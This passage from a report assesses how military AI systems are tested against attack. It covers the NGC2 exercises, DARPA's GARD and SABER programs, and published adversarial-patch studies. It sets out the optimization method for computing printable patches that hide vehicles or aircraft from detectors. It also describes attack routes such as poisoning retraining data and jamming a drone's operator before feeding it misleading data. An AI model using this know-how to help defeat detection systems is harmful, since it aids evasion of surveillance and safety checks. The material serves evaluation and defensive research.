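Monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it, Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel told Axios. This suggests that the Army had fixed at least part of the lack of visibility Chiulli complained about. But Rangel didn't say what the investigators found, so it may have been a false alarm. Even a false alarm would leave a unit in combat without the application, and an enemy might try to trigger a quarantine on purpose.

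Army Cyber Command has also assessed NGC2's defenses over the past year and passed its findings to the developers. It has not published them.

On July 29, the day the exercise ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to expand to more units. Ellis was more reserved, calling the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The more than 100 assessors had presumably not finished their analysis by then, although officials also had results from ten months of smaller tests. Lawrence (2026) reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps, based in Texas, was receiving a baseline version by September.

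### Operation Jailbreak

The Army's Operation Jailbreak, which ran from May to August 2026, sounds like a security test. Ceder (2026), in *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*, even writes that it asked defense companies to break into each other's networks. In fact, the companies came to connect their products. In consumer technology, "jailbreaking" a phone means removing the limits its maker set, and the Army borrowed the word in that sense. (In chatbot red teaming it means getting a model to break its rules.)

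DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026) describes engineers at Fort Carson, Colorado, trying to get missile systems, tanks and drones to exchange data. To take part, companies had to open their interfaces to the Army and their competitors. By the end of May, about 600 people from more than 50 companies had connected over 70 military systems. The U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026) mentions cyber teams at the event but gives no security findings. According to the article, the hardening and rigorous testing are left to laboratories in Alabama and Maryland.

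The operation is therefore evidence about interoperability, not resistance to attack. It may have increased the need for security tests, because each new connection is another route for false data. Officials said in late May that some of the connected systems were already in the Middle East, while the Army still described the hardening as a plan. Those systems may have been tested first, but neither account mentions it. The Army had good reason to hurry, because its soldiers there were facing Iranian attack drones and needed air defenses that could share data.

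### How to attack a staff tool

The public results from Fort Irwin and Ivy Mass cover radios, people and software in general. None describes an attack on an AI tool that sorts reports or recommends actions, although soldiers at Capstone 6 found some of NGC2's AI applications useful.

Testers could run such a test without a desert training range by recording an hour of messages from an exercise and replaying them to staffs that use the tool. They would replay the hour complete, then with a third of the messages missing, then with every message five minutes late, and finally with ten forged reports mixed in. A different but similar staff would take each version, so that nobody had already seen the answers. After each run, the testers would compare the staff's list of threats with the enemy's true positions. They would also record whether the tool warned that its data was old or incomplete.

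The control group would be staffs who read the same messages without the tool. Suppose they accept three of the ten forged reports, while staffs with the tool accept eight. If the reports are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction only about 3% of the time, so the tool has probably made its users easier to fool. If both groups accept eight, the weakness is in how the Army checks its messages, and a better model would probably not fix it.

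## Laboratory experiments: computed patterns and printed patches

Laboratory tests can establish whether a particular pattern made the software fail, which exercises do not. Engineers can run a detector thousands of times on the same image with and without the pattern, changing nothing else.

Most of these experiments concern adversarial patches. On a computer, a good patch can make a detector miss nearly every vehicle or aircraft. The effect usually shrinks when someone prints the patch, when the camera moves away, or when the attacker has never had access to the target model.

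### How to compute a patch

An attacker who wants to hide a vehicle looks for the printable pattern that gives the lowest detection score, averaged over many images and over changes of angle, distance and light. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, use a loss (a quantity that the software makes as small as it can) with one term for the score, one for smoothness and one for printable colors. The averaging is a standard method called expectation over transformation, which Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, also use. Put together, the search is for

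p* = the p that minimizes E[ S( f( t(x, p) ) ) ] + γ·TV(p) + δ·NPS(p)

- *p* is the patch, a grid of colored cells, and *p** is the best one.
- *x* is an image from the training set, and *t* is a random change in the patch's angle, size and brightness. So *t*(*x*, *p*) is the image with the changed patch pasted in.
- *f* is the detector, and *S* is the highest score it gives to any object in the image.
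- *E* is the average over the images and the random changes.
- TV(*p*), or total variation, adds up the color differences between neighboring cells, so a smooth patch has a low value.
- NPS(*p*), the non-printability score, is high when the patch has colors that a printer can't reproduce.
- *γ* and *δ* set how much smoothness and printability count.

The software starts with a patch of random colors, pastes it into a batch of images and runs the detector. It then works backward through the detector's calculations to find which small change to each cell would lower the loss, and makes those changes to the patch while leaving the detector unchanged. The patch stops improving after hundreds or thousands of rounds.

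The average matters because the attacker can't choose the camera's position. A pattern that scores 0.1 from one height and 0.9 from another averages 0.5, so the software would instead select one that scores 0.4 from both.

Smoothness helps the patch survive the camera. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give the number of patch cells that fall within one image pixel as

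ρ = R·g / s

where *R* is the number of cells across the patch, *g* the width of ground that one pixel covers, and *s* the width of the patch. With 256 cells, 5.6 centimeters of ground per pixel and a two-meter patch, *ρ* is about 7. The camera blurs every seven cells into one pixel, and any finer detail is lost.

Too much smoothing also weakens the attack. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a patch computed without the smoothness term lowered the detector's scores by 33% on average. Giving the term a moderate weight increased the reduction to 81%, but a very heavy weight brought it down to 47% because the patch became almost a single color.

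### Hiding aircraft on a screen

The Dutch research organization TNO and co-authors from the Dutch defense ministry used this method to hide parked airplanes. Their paper, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), starts from the problem that planes are hard to cover with nets. If software searches drone footage first and passes only its detections to a person, a patch needs to fool only the software.

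The researchers computed patches on 2,200 aerial images that contained airplanes and tested them on 850 others. They targeted YOLOv2, a public detector they knew everything about. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on one consumer graphics card, so computing power is no barrier to this attack.

For comparison, they put patches of random noise in the same places. The scores below are average precision, which combines precision and recall across all alert thresholds. The detector's own results on the clean images count as 100%, so planes it missed in those images don't affect the scores.

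| Patch | Share of the box around the plane | With random noise | With the computed pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, on the plane | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the plane | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the plane | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The noise patches served as a control, which Root's game with the Marines lacked. Half of the large patch's effect came from covering part of the plane, so it is weaker evidence for the method than it would seem without this control. The small patch is more convincing, because a noise patch of that size did almost nothing.

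Two results suggest the attack is fragile. The large patch's pattern, used at the small size, lowered average precision by only 23.6 points compared with noise, while the small patch's own pattern lowered it by 56. A less colorful patch, which people would find harder to notice, was also much weaker.

The team never printed a patch. They thought a printed one would probably have a similar effect, because they had added noise, rotation and contrast changes during the search. Later experiments suggest this was too optimistic.

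### GARD and the Armory test platform

DARPA's main program on such attacks was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). In announcing it, DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a model classified as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. The agency complained that existing defenses worked only against specific attacks chosen in advance.

GARD therefore aimed to explain in theory why models are vulnerable, to build defenses against broad categories of attack, and to test them in realistic scenarios. According to DARPA's program page, *GARD*, the researchers came from IBM, MITRE, Google, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies. They built Armory, a platform for testing different defenses against the same attacks under the same conditions. It works alongside the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses. DARPA released the tools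 to the public (DARPA 2021).

This addressed two problems: a defense will look strong if its inventor tests it only against one old attack, and two defenses tested on different images can't be compared.

DARPA planned to end GARD in fiscal 2024. It requested $10 million for that year and nothing for the next, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek called the program's defenses state of the art and said some had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He gave no figures for how well they had withstood attacks.

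The tools have remained available after the program ended. Developers now reserve the original code, *GARD-Armory*, for GARD's own researchers and offer everyone else a successor, *Armory-library*. The Pentagon's own AI test kit includes a selection from the toolbox, described in *Introduction to HEART*. Military testers can therefore run these attacks fairly easily, but this doesn't show how often they do.

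### MITRE's photographs of printed patches

APRICOT, which DARPA lists among GARD's products, is a collection of 1,011 photographs of printed patches. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, computed 60 patches against three public detectors. Each patch was meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as a person, a suitcase or a clock. The attacker computes such a patch by replacing *S* in the formula with a loss that is low when the detector gives the patch the chosen label.

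In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers used their phones to photograph the printed patches in public places, indoors and outdoors, from whatever distances and angles they liked. Braunegg and colleagues also digitally pasted the same patches into ordinary images. They then ran all three detectors on both sets of images, which tested each patch against the model it was computed on and two others.

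The table gives the share of patches that produced the chosen false object, as a simple average over the pairs of patch and detector.

| | Model known to the attacker | Different model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pasted in on a computer | 37% | 12% |
| Printed and photographed | 9% | 4% |

The printed patches were about three quarters less effective than those pasted in on the computer, probably mostly because they were smaller in the image. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, and the photographed ones typically about 2%. Among patches that filled less than 10%, the success rates against the three known models were 7%, 3% and 5% on the computer and 15%, 1% and 1% in print, so the average did not drop.

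Printing still lowered the rate on a looser measure, which counts any false object whatever its label. For small patches and known models, the average fell from 65% to 27%. But this measure is weaker evidence of an attack, because the detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. A plain, brightly colored sheet might have caused some of the same errors, and the published results don't include a rate for one.

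The results for unknown models are also less consistent than the averages suggest. Patches computed on the SSD detector produced the chosen object 14% of the time on another detector, but only 6% of the time on SSD itself. An easily fooled model can therefore be at more risk from an attacker who doesn't know it than a robust model is from one who knows it completely.

MITRE trained a detector to look for patches as well as ordinary objects, and it found the patches in the photographs with an average precision of 94%. A version trained on patches of random noise did about as well, so the detector probably recognized the patches by their shape, color and texture. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added exact outlines of the patches to the collection, to help test software that finds and removes them. An attacker who knew about such a defense could presumably compute a less conspicuous but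 less effective patch.

### One pattern for every vehicle and every height

The newer aerial studies come from universities, but they also target vehicles filmed from above by a drone. Shrestha and colleagues, who work in Thailand and Australia, computed decals for the flat upper surfaces of vehicles in a simulator. They mainly attacked SegFormer-B0, a model that marks which pixels of an image belong to a vehicle, and had full access to it. They counted an attack as successful when the model recognized a vehicle in the clean image but not in the image with the decal.

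| Change in conditions | Easier condition | Harder condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A decal made for a single image, then one decal for all of them | 24 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Camera height of 19–30 meters, then 50–63 meters | 69% | 4% |
| Camera within 10° of straight down, then tilted 50–60° | 29% | 1% |

The first row may explain why published pictures of these attacks look so dramatic. A decal made for one image, with no limits on its colors, removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A decal of the same kind that had to work on every vehicle removed 6.5%. The universal decal is the relevant one for an army, which can't print a new decal for each frame of an enemy's video.

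When the researchers limited the decal to colors they had measured on an actual printer, its performance suffered less than one might expect. It did better against some models and worse against others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Success rates also varied among models that the attacker had no access to, from 2% to 78%. The decals had almost no effect on four ordinary detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles. At best, they succeeded 2.6 percentage points more often than an unoptimized decal of the same size. Against one detector, they succeeded 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the unoptimized decal. Without that comparison, the whole 5.3% would have been attributed to the adversarial attack.

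The team then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down heights. The decal never succeeded in the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of heights. By the formula used earlier for the eight Marines, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%. The team compares this result with a simulated rate of 12%, which the test can't rule out. It is even harder to draw conclusions about RetinaNet, the detector in the published photographs, because the simulated success rate against it was only about 5%. At that rate, 21 tries would produce no successes about a third of the time, even if the printed decal worked as well as the simulated one. Shrestha and colleagues warn against using the result as evidence about full-sized vehicles outdoors.

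Some evidence suggests that printed patches affect detectors looking at real cars. Woo and Lee describe tests with a sheet about 1.2 meters long on a car's roof and cameras about 40 and 60 meters up, although their results table cites an earlier study by Du and colleagues (2022). The detector's average score fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal value. How many cars it would have missed depends on the alert threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9, halving that to 0.45 hides it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.4. The table also has no result for a plain printed sheet for comparison. In computer tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered scores by 29%.

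The best place for the patch differed between the computer tests and the printed tests. On the computer, strips laid on the ground around the car lowered scores by 86%, compared with 73% for a roof patch. In the printed tests on a side street, the strips did worse than the roof patch. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, whereas strips on the ground are easily misaligned.

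The paper also concludes that simulating rain, fog and snow during the search doesn't help the attacker, because scores fell less with it. But its table also shows that the detector's average precision was lower with simulated weather in all three layouts, for example 4.1% instead of 6.0% for the roof patch, which suggests that the simulation did help.

### Radar and text prompts

Armies also want software to recognize vehicles in synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Paint makes little difference to radar, so an attacker has to change the echoes. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the research organization RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots.

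Placing a reflector on each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back up to 56%. This defense works if the defender has noticed the attack and collected examples. A human analyst can also use the reflectors to find the vehicles.

*SRAW-Attack* (2026) fools a radar recognition model by slightly warping the image on a computer. An enemy would need access to the image itself, so the attack is far removed from battlefield conditions. A more useful finding is that the model relied more on the background than on the vehicle, so it could fail on new terrain even without an attack.

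Shrestha and colleagues also tested their decals on CLIPSeg, a model that marks whatever object a user names in words. The decals made it lose 43% to 55% of the vehicles when the prompt was "a car", although the team had not computed them on that model. Changing the prompt to "a parked car" barely helped. Some of the effect may have come simply from covering part of the vehicle. Even so, neither a more flexible model nor a reworded prompt is a reliable defense against a patch.

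### Could an enemy do it?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They argue that an enemy would struggle to learn enough about the model and to place a working pattern in the camera's view, and that simpler tricks often work better.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in the California desert in which a drone filmed a Jeep in 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet. The team used versions of a public detector, Faster R-CNN, most of them trained further on overhead images. In computer tests, the patches cut detection almost to zero. In the desert, some printed patches made the software split the Jeep into two objects from about 100 feet, but they stopped working above that height.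 The paper nevertheless calls the printed attacks "entirely ineffective".

This is better evidence than a digital test, because the vehicle, sunlight and dust were real. But the test covered only one Jeep and one attack method, and Hartnett and colleagues say that some of their evaluations were qualitative. One of the models often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. Two of the three image sets that the researchers used to compute their patches looked quite unlike the test site, although the third showed a Humvee in the California desert. A real enemy could use better-matched images, since an army can film its own trucks on its own ground as often as it likes.

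The height limit is similar to the steep fall above 30 meters in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, but height matters mainly because it reduces the number of pixels on the target. Zhang and colleagues seem to exaggerate when they say that an attacker facing distant surveillance cameras might need patches the size of football fields. A camera that can recognize a truck from far away must have a lens that puts enough pixels on the truck, and a patch on the roof covers a proportional share of them. The attacker's harder problem is not knowing in advance which lens or angle the other side will use.

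They also calculate that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would let the software identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. This assumes that frames are independent, but neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next hundred, until the drone turns. Occasional correct detections would also be hard to pick out if the software raised false alarms at a similar rate. They are still right that a patch has to keep working for as long as the drone has the vehicle in view.

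RAND's argument about access is weaker, partly because its own data undercut it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to sort simple pictures into ten classes, which it did with 73% accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and trained a substitute model on other pictures, cut it to 18%. Either result would make the model useless.

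Models and data are also often public, or similar to something public. The RAND team's overhead images included a satellite collection that the Pentagon helped assemble and a set of car images from the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Woo and Lee trained their detector on the same car images. An enemy could train a stand-in model on such data without stealing anything, although a military system would probably also be trained on secret data.

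The small-model test overstates how easily an attacker could fool an unknown model, because the attacker in the test could change every pixel of the picture. The APRICOT results suggest that a printed patch would succeed much less often. A truck crew also can't find out which kind of model is overhead, so they would be risking their lives by relying on a decal that works on 78% of vehicles against one unfamiliar model and 2% against another.

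So placing the pattern is a bigger obstacle than getting access to the model, and simpler methods may work better than computed patterns. RAND didn't run the obvious test of comparing the patches with a camouflage net or a tarpaulin. It did compare a computed attack with a simpler one on software that identifies speakers by voice. The computed attack reduced the software's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while lowering the recording's sampling rate by a tenth, which listeners didn't notice, reduced it to 32%. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than adversarial mathematics for an attacker who already has access to the network.

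RAND studied only attacks that hide things and left false objects, the kind MITRE photographed, for later work. False objects may be more practical, because an army can lay printed sheets on empty ground, make them as large as it likes and lose them without much consequence.

A successful laboratory attack, whether with a noise patch or a plain decal used for comparison, proves that the model has a weakness, which is enough reason for a developer to fix it or add a second sensor. It doesn't measure a truck's chance of surviving when a drone flies over, which also depends on the lens, the flight path and whether anyone watches the video. A viewer would probably notice a brightly colored square on the roof of an otherwise hidden truck. Measuring the chance of survival requires real vehicles, repeated runs and people watching the video, which is roughly what DARPA's SABER program set out to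 provide.

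## DARPA's SABER program: repeated attacks on robotic vehicles and drones

DARPA plans to have a SABER red team attack a self-driving ground vehicle in four week-long experiments, then do the same to a drone. It launched the program in March 2025 and awarded the first contracts in early 2026. It has published the program's design in some detail but no results.

### Why DARPA said operational AI red teaming did not exist

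The Pentagon had no operational AI red teaming in March 2025, according to Bastian's slides for prospective bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Bastian compared AI security with ordinary cybersecurity, which military testers assess in six steps. In the first three, they establish the requirements, map how an attacker could get in and look for vulnerabilities with the developers. In the last, a team attacks the system as an enemy would.

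For AI, Bastian found only rough versions of the first three steps. People had ideas about requirements and ways to gain access, and they looked for vulnerabilities in isolation. He also said the Pentagon lacked adequate tools, procedures for combining attacks, a suitable test ground, and guidelines for certifying and using an AI red team.

The claim is a little too strong. A safer one is that the Pentagon had no standing team that attacked complete AI-enabled systems by every available route. RAND's researchers had already filmed a Jeep with printed patches in the California desert, but they used a public detector and one type of attack. Allied forces had also attacked robotic vehicles in trials.

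The formal solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues more carefully that laboratory work gives a high upper bound on the damage attacks could do, but that nobody knows how close they would come to it in the field.

### Eight ways in

Research on these attacks has been "overly focused on the model", Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. His slides mark eight points where an attacker could interfere, beginning long before the vehicle leaves its base:

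| Stage | What an attacker could do |
| --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Change the surroundings so that sensors record misleading training data; tamper with the sensors; corrupt the feed from the sensors to storage |
| Storing data and training the model | Break into the database and alter the data; alter the model itself |
| Using the model | Degrade the data reaching the model; probe the model for information about itself or its training data; show it an adversarial patch, or a trigger for a fault planted earlier |

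DARPA uses the term "AI kill chain" for a sequence of steps that ends with the AI failing. In one of the solicitation's examples, an attacker breaks into the data store that developers use to retrain a vehicle's vision model. The attacker alters the data so that the retrained model does badly in one kind of environment but still works on test ranges. The developers would then test the model, find nothing wrong and send it to the field.

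The red team has to gain access by itself, because the solicitation rules out handing over passwords, installing backdoors on sensors or sharing the model's weights (its trained parameters) before an attack. DARPA later told bidders that it would try several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". The latter presumably means that the red team can't even query the model. DARPA also declined to guarantee that the blue team would retrain on poisoned data, which is realistic because an enemy would have no such guarantee.

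An attack counts only if it works through the AI. The red team may steal the model's weights to design a better patch, or alter the weights so that the vehicle steers badly. It may not take over the steering directly or launch cyber attacks on the blue team's command posts.

Leaving ordinary hacking out of SABER makes sense for a small program, since other military teams already test for it. But an enemy would take over a vehicle's steering if it could. A vehicle that did well in SABER could still be easy to hijack, so the Army would need the ordinary cyber tests as well.

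DARPA also excluded generative AI. SABER covers models that interpret data, such as object detectors, and DARPA told bidders to assume that the drone would run a small model. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was red-teaming large language models but not looking at older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. This scope suited machines that the military might deploy within one to three years. The results may have little bearing on later drones that use larger, more general models.

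### Who does what, and when

Three groups take part:

- Contractors develop the attack techniques, and one of them combines everything into a toolkit.
- Blue teams lend their existing vehicles and drones and support the experiments.
- A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and government-sponsored research centers, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates them.

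The contractors and the government team together form the red team, so the government team grades attacks it has carried out itself. DARPA acknowledges that the program's score mostly measures that team's performance. A neutral white team, like the one described in NIST's glossary, would make the scores more credible.

The program lasts 24 months:

| Months | Work |
| --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Develop the first tools and prepare the exercises |
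| 5–13 | Attack the ground vehicle |
| 14–22 | Attack the drone |
| 23–24 | Write up the methods and hand over the tools |

Each nine-month exercise includes experiments of at least seven days at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds the contractors' new techniques from month 3. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York, and to assume that the ground vehicle exercise would come first, on the West Coast.

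The finished toolkit should work on other systems too. Bastian's goal is a software agent that takes a description of an AI-enabled system and recommends which attacks to try. AI agents have improved a lot since he presented the idea, so writing the agent may no longer be the hard part. The agent would still need reliable data on which attacks work outdoors, and eight experiments on two machines will provide little of it.

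### The vehicle and the drone

The ground vehicle probably runs software from RACER, another DARPA program. One bidder assumed this in a question, and DARPA didn't correct the assumption in its answer. Seattle is also consistent with this, because one of the companies that grew out of RACER has its roots in a University of Washington laboratory.

DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes software that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road without GPS or a premade map. Blackhorse sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance at Fort Irwin in November 2025.

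RACER's software predicts what the ground is like beyond its view, and drives more cautiously when its predictions are uncertain. That suggests an easy attack. The red team could scatter odd-looking objects along the route to repeatedly make its predictions uncertain and slow the vehicle, without having to make the software mistake a bush for a wall.

Such an attack would score well because the main measure in the ground exercise is the vehicle's average speed. Speed is easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect some serious failures. If false data sent the vehicle into a minefield at its normal 20 km/h, its average speed up to that point would be unchanged. Bastian includes safety and navigation among the things an attack might affect, but the score doesn't measure them.

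RACER's manager also says developers can retrain a model in a day instead of weeks. Faster retraining would help them respond to a new attack, but it would also leave less time to check whether someone had tampered with the new data.

The drone exercise combines electronic warfare with attacks on the AI, whereas a patch test or a jamming test covers only one of these. The developers are adding AI so that the drone can finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming cuts off its operator. In Bastian's outline, the red team uses electronic warfare to remove or hijack human control, then feeds the AI misleading data when jamming has cut off the person most likely to notice that the drone is heading for the wrong place.

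The measure for the drone is the share of missions it completes. DARPA told bidders that the red team would also have to affect a human supervisor's decisions, but neither measure separates the supervisor's mistakes from the software's.

### How DARPA scores the red team

The score combines the harm an attack does with the time and money it takes:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C), where P = N/B

- *B* is the system's normal performance, such as its average speed, and *N* is its performance under attack. So *P* is the share of performance that survives the attack.
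- *T* is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, as a share of some maximum.
- *C* is the cost, also as a share of a maximum.
- *θP*, *θT* and *θC* are weights that add up to one and set how much each part counts.

A higher *R* is better for the red team. DARPA wants it to rise 10% above the baseline by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth.

Here is an invented case with weights of 0.5 for performance, 0.3 for time and 0.2 for cost. The vehicle normally averages 20 km/h. In the baseline experiment, the red team slows it to 12 km/h, so *P* is 0.6. With *T* at 0.8 and *C* at 0.5,

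R = 1 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56

The table compares this with three later attacks:

| Attack | Speed under attack | T | C | R | Change in R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 12 km/h | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.56 | |
| More harmful and quicker | 9 km/h | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.11 | +35% |
| Only quicker | 12 km/h | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.04 | +31% |
| Nearly free, nearly harmless | 19 km/h | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | +33% |

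In the third row, the team comfortably beats the 20% target without slowing the vehicle any further. This is partly reasonable, because an attack that soldiers can set up in an hour is more dangerous than one that takes a day, even if both do the same damage.

The last row is harder to defend, because an attack that takes 1 km/h off the vehicle's speed scores almost as well as one that takes off 11. With these weights, a free and instant attack that did no harm would score 2.0, well above the baseline, because savings in time and cost can make up for the lack of harm.

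DARPA would presumably reject such an attack, since it defines an attack effect as something that degrades or denies the system's operation. It also says it wants the score to show a range of workable trade-offs, not one winner. But neither the slides nor the solicitation sets a minimum amount of harm, though adding one would be a simple fix.

The maximum time also affects *R*, and DARPA planned to set it only after seeing the baseline results. Suppose the baseline attack takes 8 hours and a later one takes 3, with the same harm and cost. If the maximum is 10 hours, *T* falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and *R* rises 31%, which beats the 20% target. If the maximum is 40 hours, *T* falls from 0.2 to 0.075 and *R* rises only 9%, which misses the 10% target.

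The weights may also change between the two exercises, so an *R* of 2 could mean different things for the vehicle and the drone. Readers would learn more from the speeds, hours and dollars themselves.

A slow attack is at a disadvantage unless the maximum time is very long. Poisoning a model's training data could take months, while a crew could set out a printed sheet in minutes. Poisoning might still be the greater danger, because the developers could install the damaged model on every vehicle they have.

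### An upside-down ratio and a backwards proxy

Bastian's slides define *N* as the system's performance under attack, but for the drone exercise they mistakenly list it as the mission failure rate. Dividing the failure rate under attack by the normal success rate reverses the meaning of *P*.

Suppose that the drone normally completes 90% of its missions. A useless attack leaves that at 90%, and a strong one cuts it to 30%. With the same weights as before, and *T* and *C* both at 0.5, the two versions of *N* give opposite rankings:

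| What N measures | Useless attack | Strong attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate, as in the slides | P = 0.11, R = 3.27 | P = 0.78, R = 1.57 |
| Success rate | P = 1.00, R = 1.33 | P = 0.33, R = 2.40 |

With the failure rate, the useless attack scores more than twice as high as the strong one, and an attack that stopped every mission would push *P* above 1. In the solicitation, issued the same day, DARPA uses the same performance measure with and without the attack and states that *P* lies between zero and one. The failure rate in the slides is therefore probably a mistake, and the program's evaluators would surely notice if useless attacks scored higher than strong ones.

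The other difficulty is that Bastian calls 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk, but 1/*R* falls as the red team improves. In the ground vehicle example, it drops from 0.64 to 0.475 when the team learns to slow the vehicle more and sooner. If 1/*R* measured risk, that drop would mean the vehicle had become about a quarter safer.

1/*R* works better as a rough measure of resilience, since it is high when attacks are slow, expensive and ineffective. *R* would at least increase with risk, but it leaves out how likely an enemy is to try the attack. *R* can also rise between month 1 and month 9 because the red team has learned more about how to attack the vehicle, even though the vehicle was just as vulnerable at the start.

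### What a 40% rise would show

SABER's stated hypothesis is that a red team with the new tools and procedures can assess these systems better than a team without them. The design doesn't isolate the effect of the tools and procedures, because it compares one team's early attacks, made with existing tools, with the program's later ones. After nine months of studying one vehicle, the team would probably do better even with the old tools.

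A second team could help show how much of the first team's improvement came from practice and how much from new tools. It would attend the same experiments and learn what the first team learned, but would use only the existing tools throughout. If its score rose by 30% and the first team's by 40%, most of the first team's gain would have come from practice.

Differences in access could also distort the comparison. A team that could only watch the vehicle in month 1 but has the model's weights in month 9 should do better the second time, even if its tools haven't improved. Each level of access would therefore need its own scores.

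The terrain will change too, because Bastian plans to test the ground vehicle in increasingly difficult environments. The testers would have to measure its normal speed again on each course as a baseline.

The blue team's software could change as well. DARPA told bidders that it was not interested in defense for SABER, as it had been for its earlier GARD program, but that the blue teams would get feedback. If a blue team fixes a flaw between experiments, *R* may fall even though the program has been useful.

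Each experiment also needs enough runs to distinguish the attack's effect from chance. Suppose a drone completes 9 of 10 missions normally and 6 of 10 under attack. If the attack had no effect, chance would still produce a drop at least that large about 15% of the time. With 36 of 40 and 24 of 40, the figure is about 0.2%. The larger test would take 80 missions, or 11 to 12 a day for a week, which seems feasible for a small drone. DARPA hasn't said how many runs it planned.

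Even excellent data on these two systems might not apply to others. Bastian argues that the methods will carry over to new systems because the vehicle and the drone differ enough in viewpoint, sensors and movement. That is plausible for the general procedure, such as planning and measuring an attack, but less likely for a particular patch, because the success of Shrestha and colleagues' decals varied widely from one model to another.

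This design is still strong compared with the evidence from Root's game and the training centers. It includes a measure of normal performance, repeated attacks and a record of what each attack cost. DARPA also said it would vary stealth in both exercises, although the score doesn't include it.

### Contracts and the missing results

Three companies have announced or received contracts worth a total of about $12.6 million:

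- BAE Systems won $3.9 million in early February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).
- Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).
- Kitware (2026), which also had a Squad X contract, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May. It is developing physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company, which specializes in autonomous systems, and will take part in field tests.

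The public accounts describe BAE's and Lockheed Martin's work in nearly identical terms, and none identifies the company building the combined toolkit. Other contractors may also be involved.

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but Lockheed Martin's contract runs from February 1, 2026 to January 31, 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks federal contracts. HigherGov (2026) lists the same dates for BAE Systems and reports 51 bids for the program.

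If DARPA's 24-month schedule started on February 1, the ground vehicle exercise began in June 2026. The first three experiments would have been due at the end of June, August and November 2026, and the fourth at the end of February 2027. The drone exercise would then last until November 2027. These dates are inferred from the contracts, and DARPA has not confirmed that any experiment took place.

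No results are public as of early December 2026. That is weak evidence of how the program is going, because participants in the field experiments need Secret clearances and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. The agency also has good reason to withhold a list of ways to stop vehicles that the Army may soon use.

Military testers could receive SABER's tools even if nothing is published. DARPA has said it intends them for the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and an Army office that supplies simulated threats. So far, the public evidence from SABER describes a method for finding vulnerabilities but does not show that any particular vehicle or drone has them.

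## Tests by allied forces and by China

Australian scientists attacked robotic vehicles outdoors in September 2023, a year and a half before DARPA launched SABER. Their trial, TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment), is probably the clearest public case of a force outside the United States red-teaming AI-enabled machines. The governments involved have disclosed the vehicles and the types of attack, but no results.

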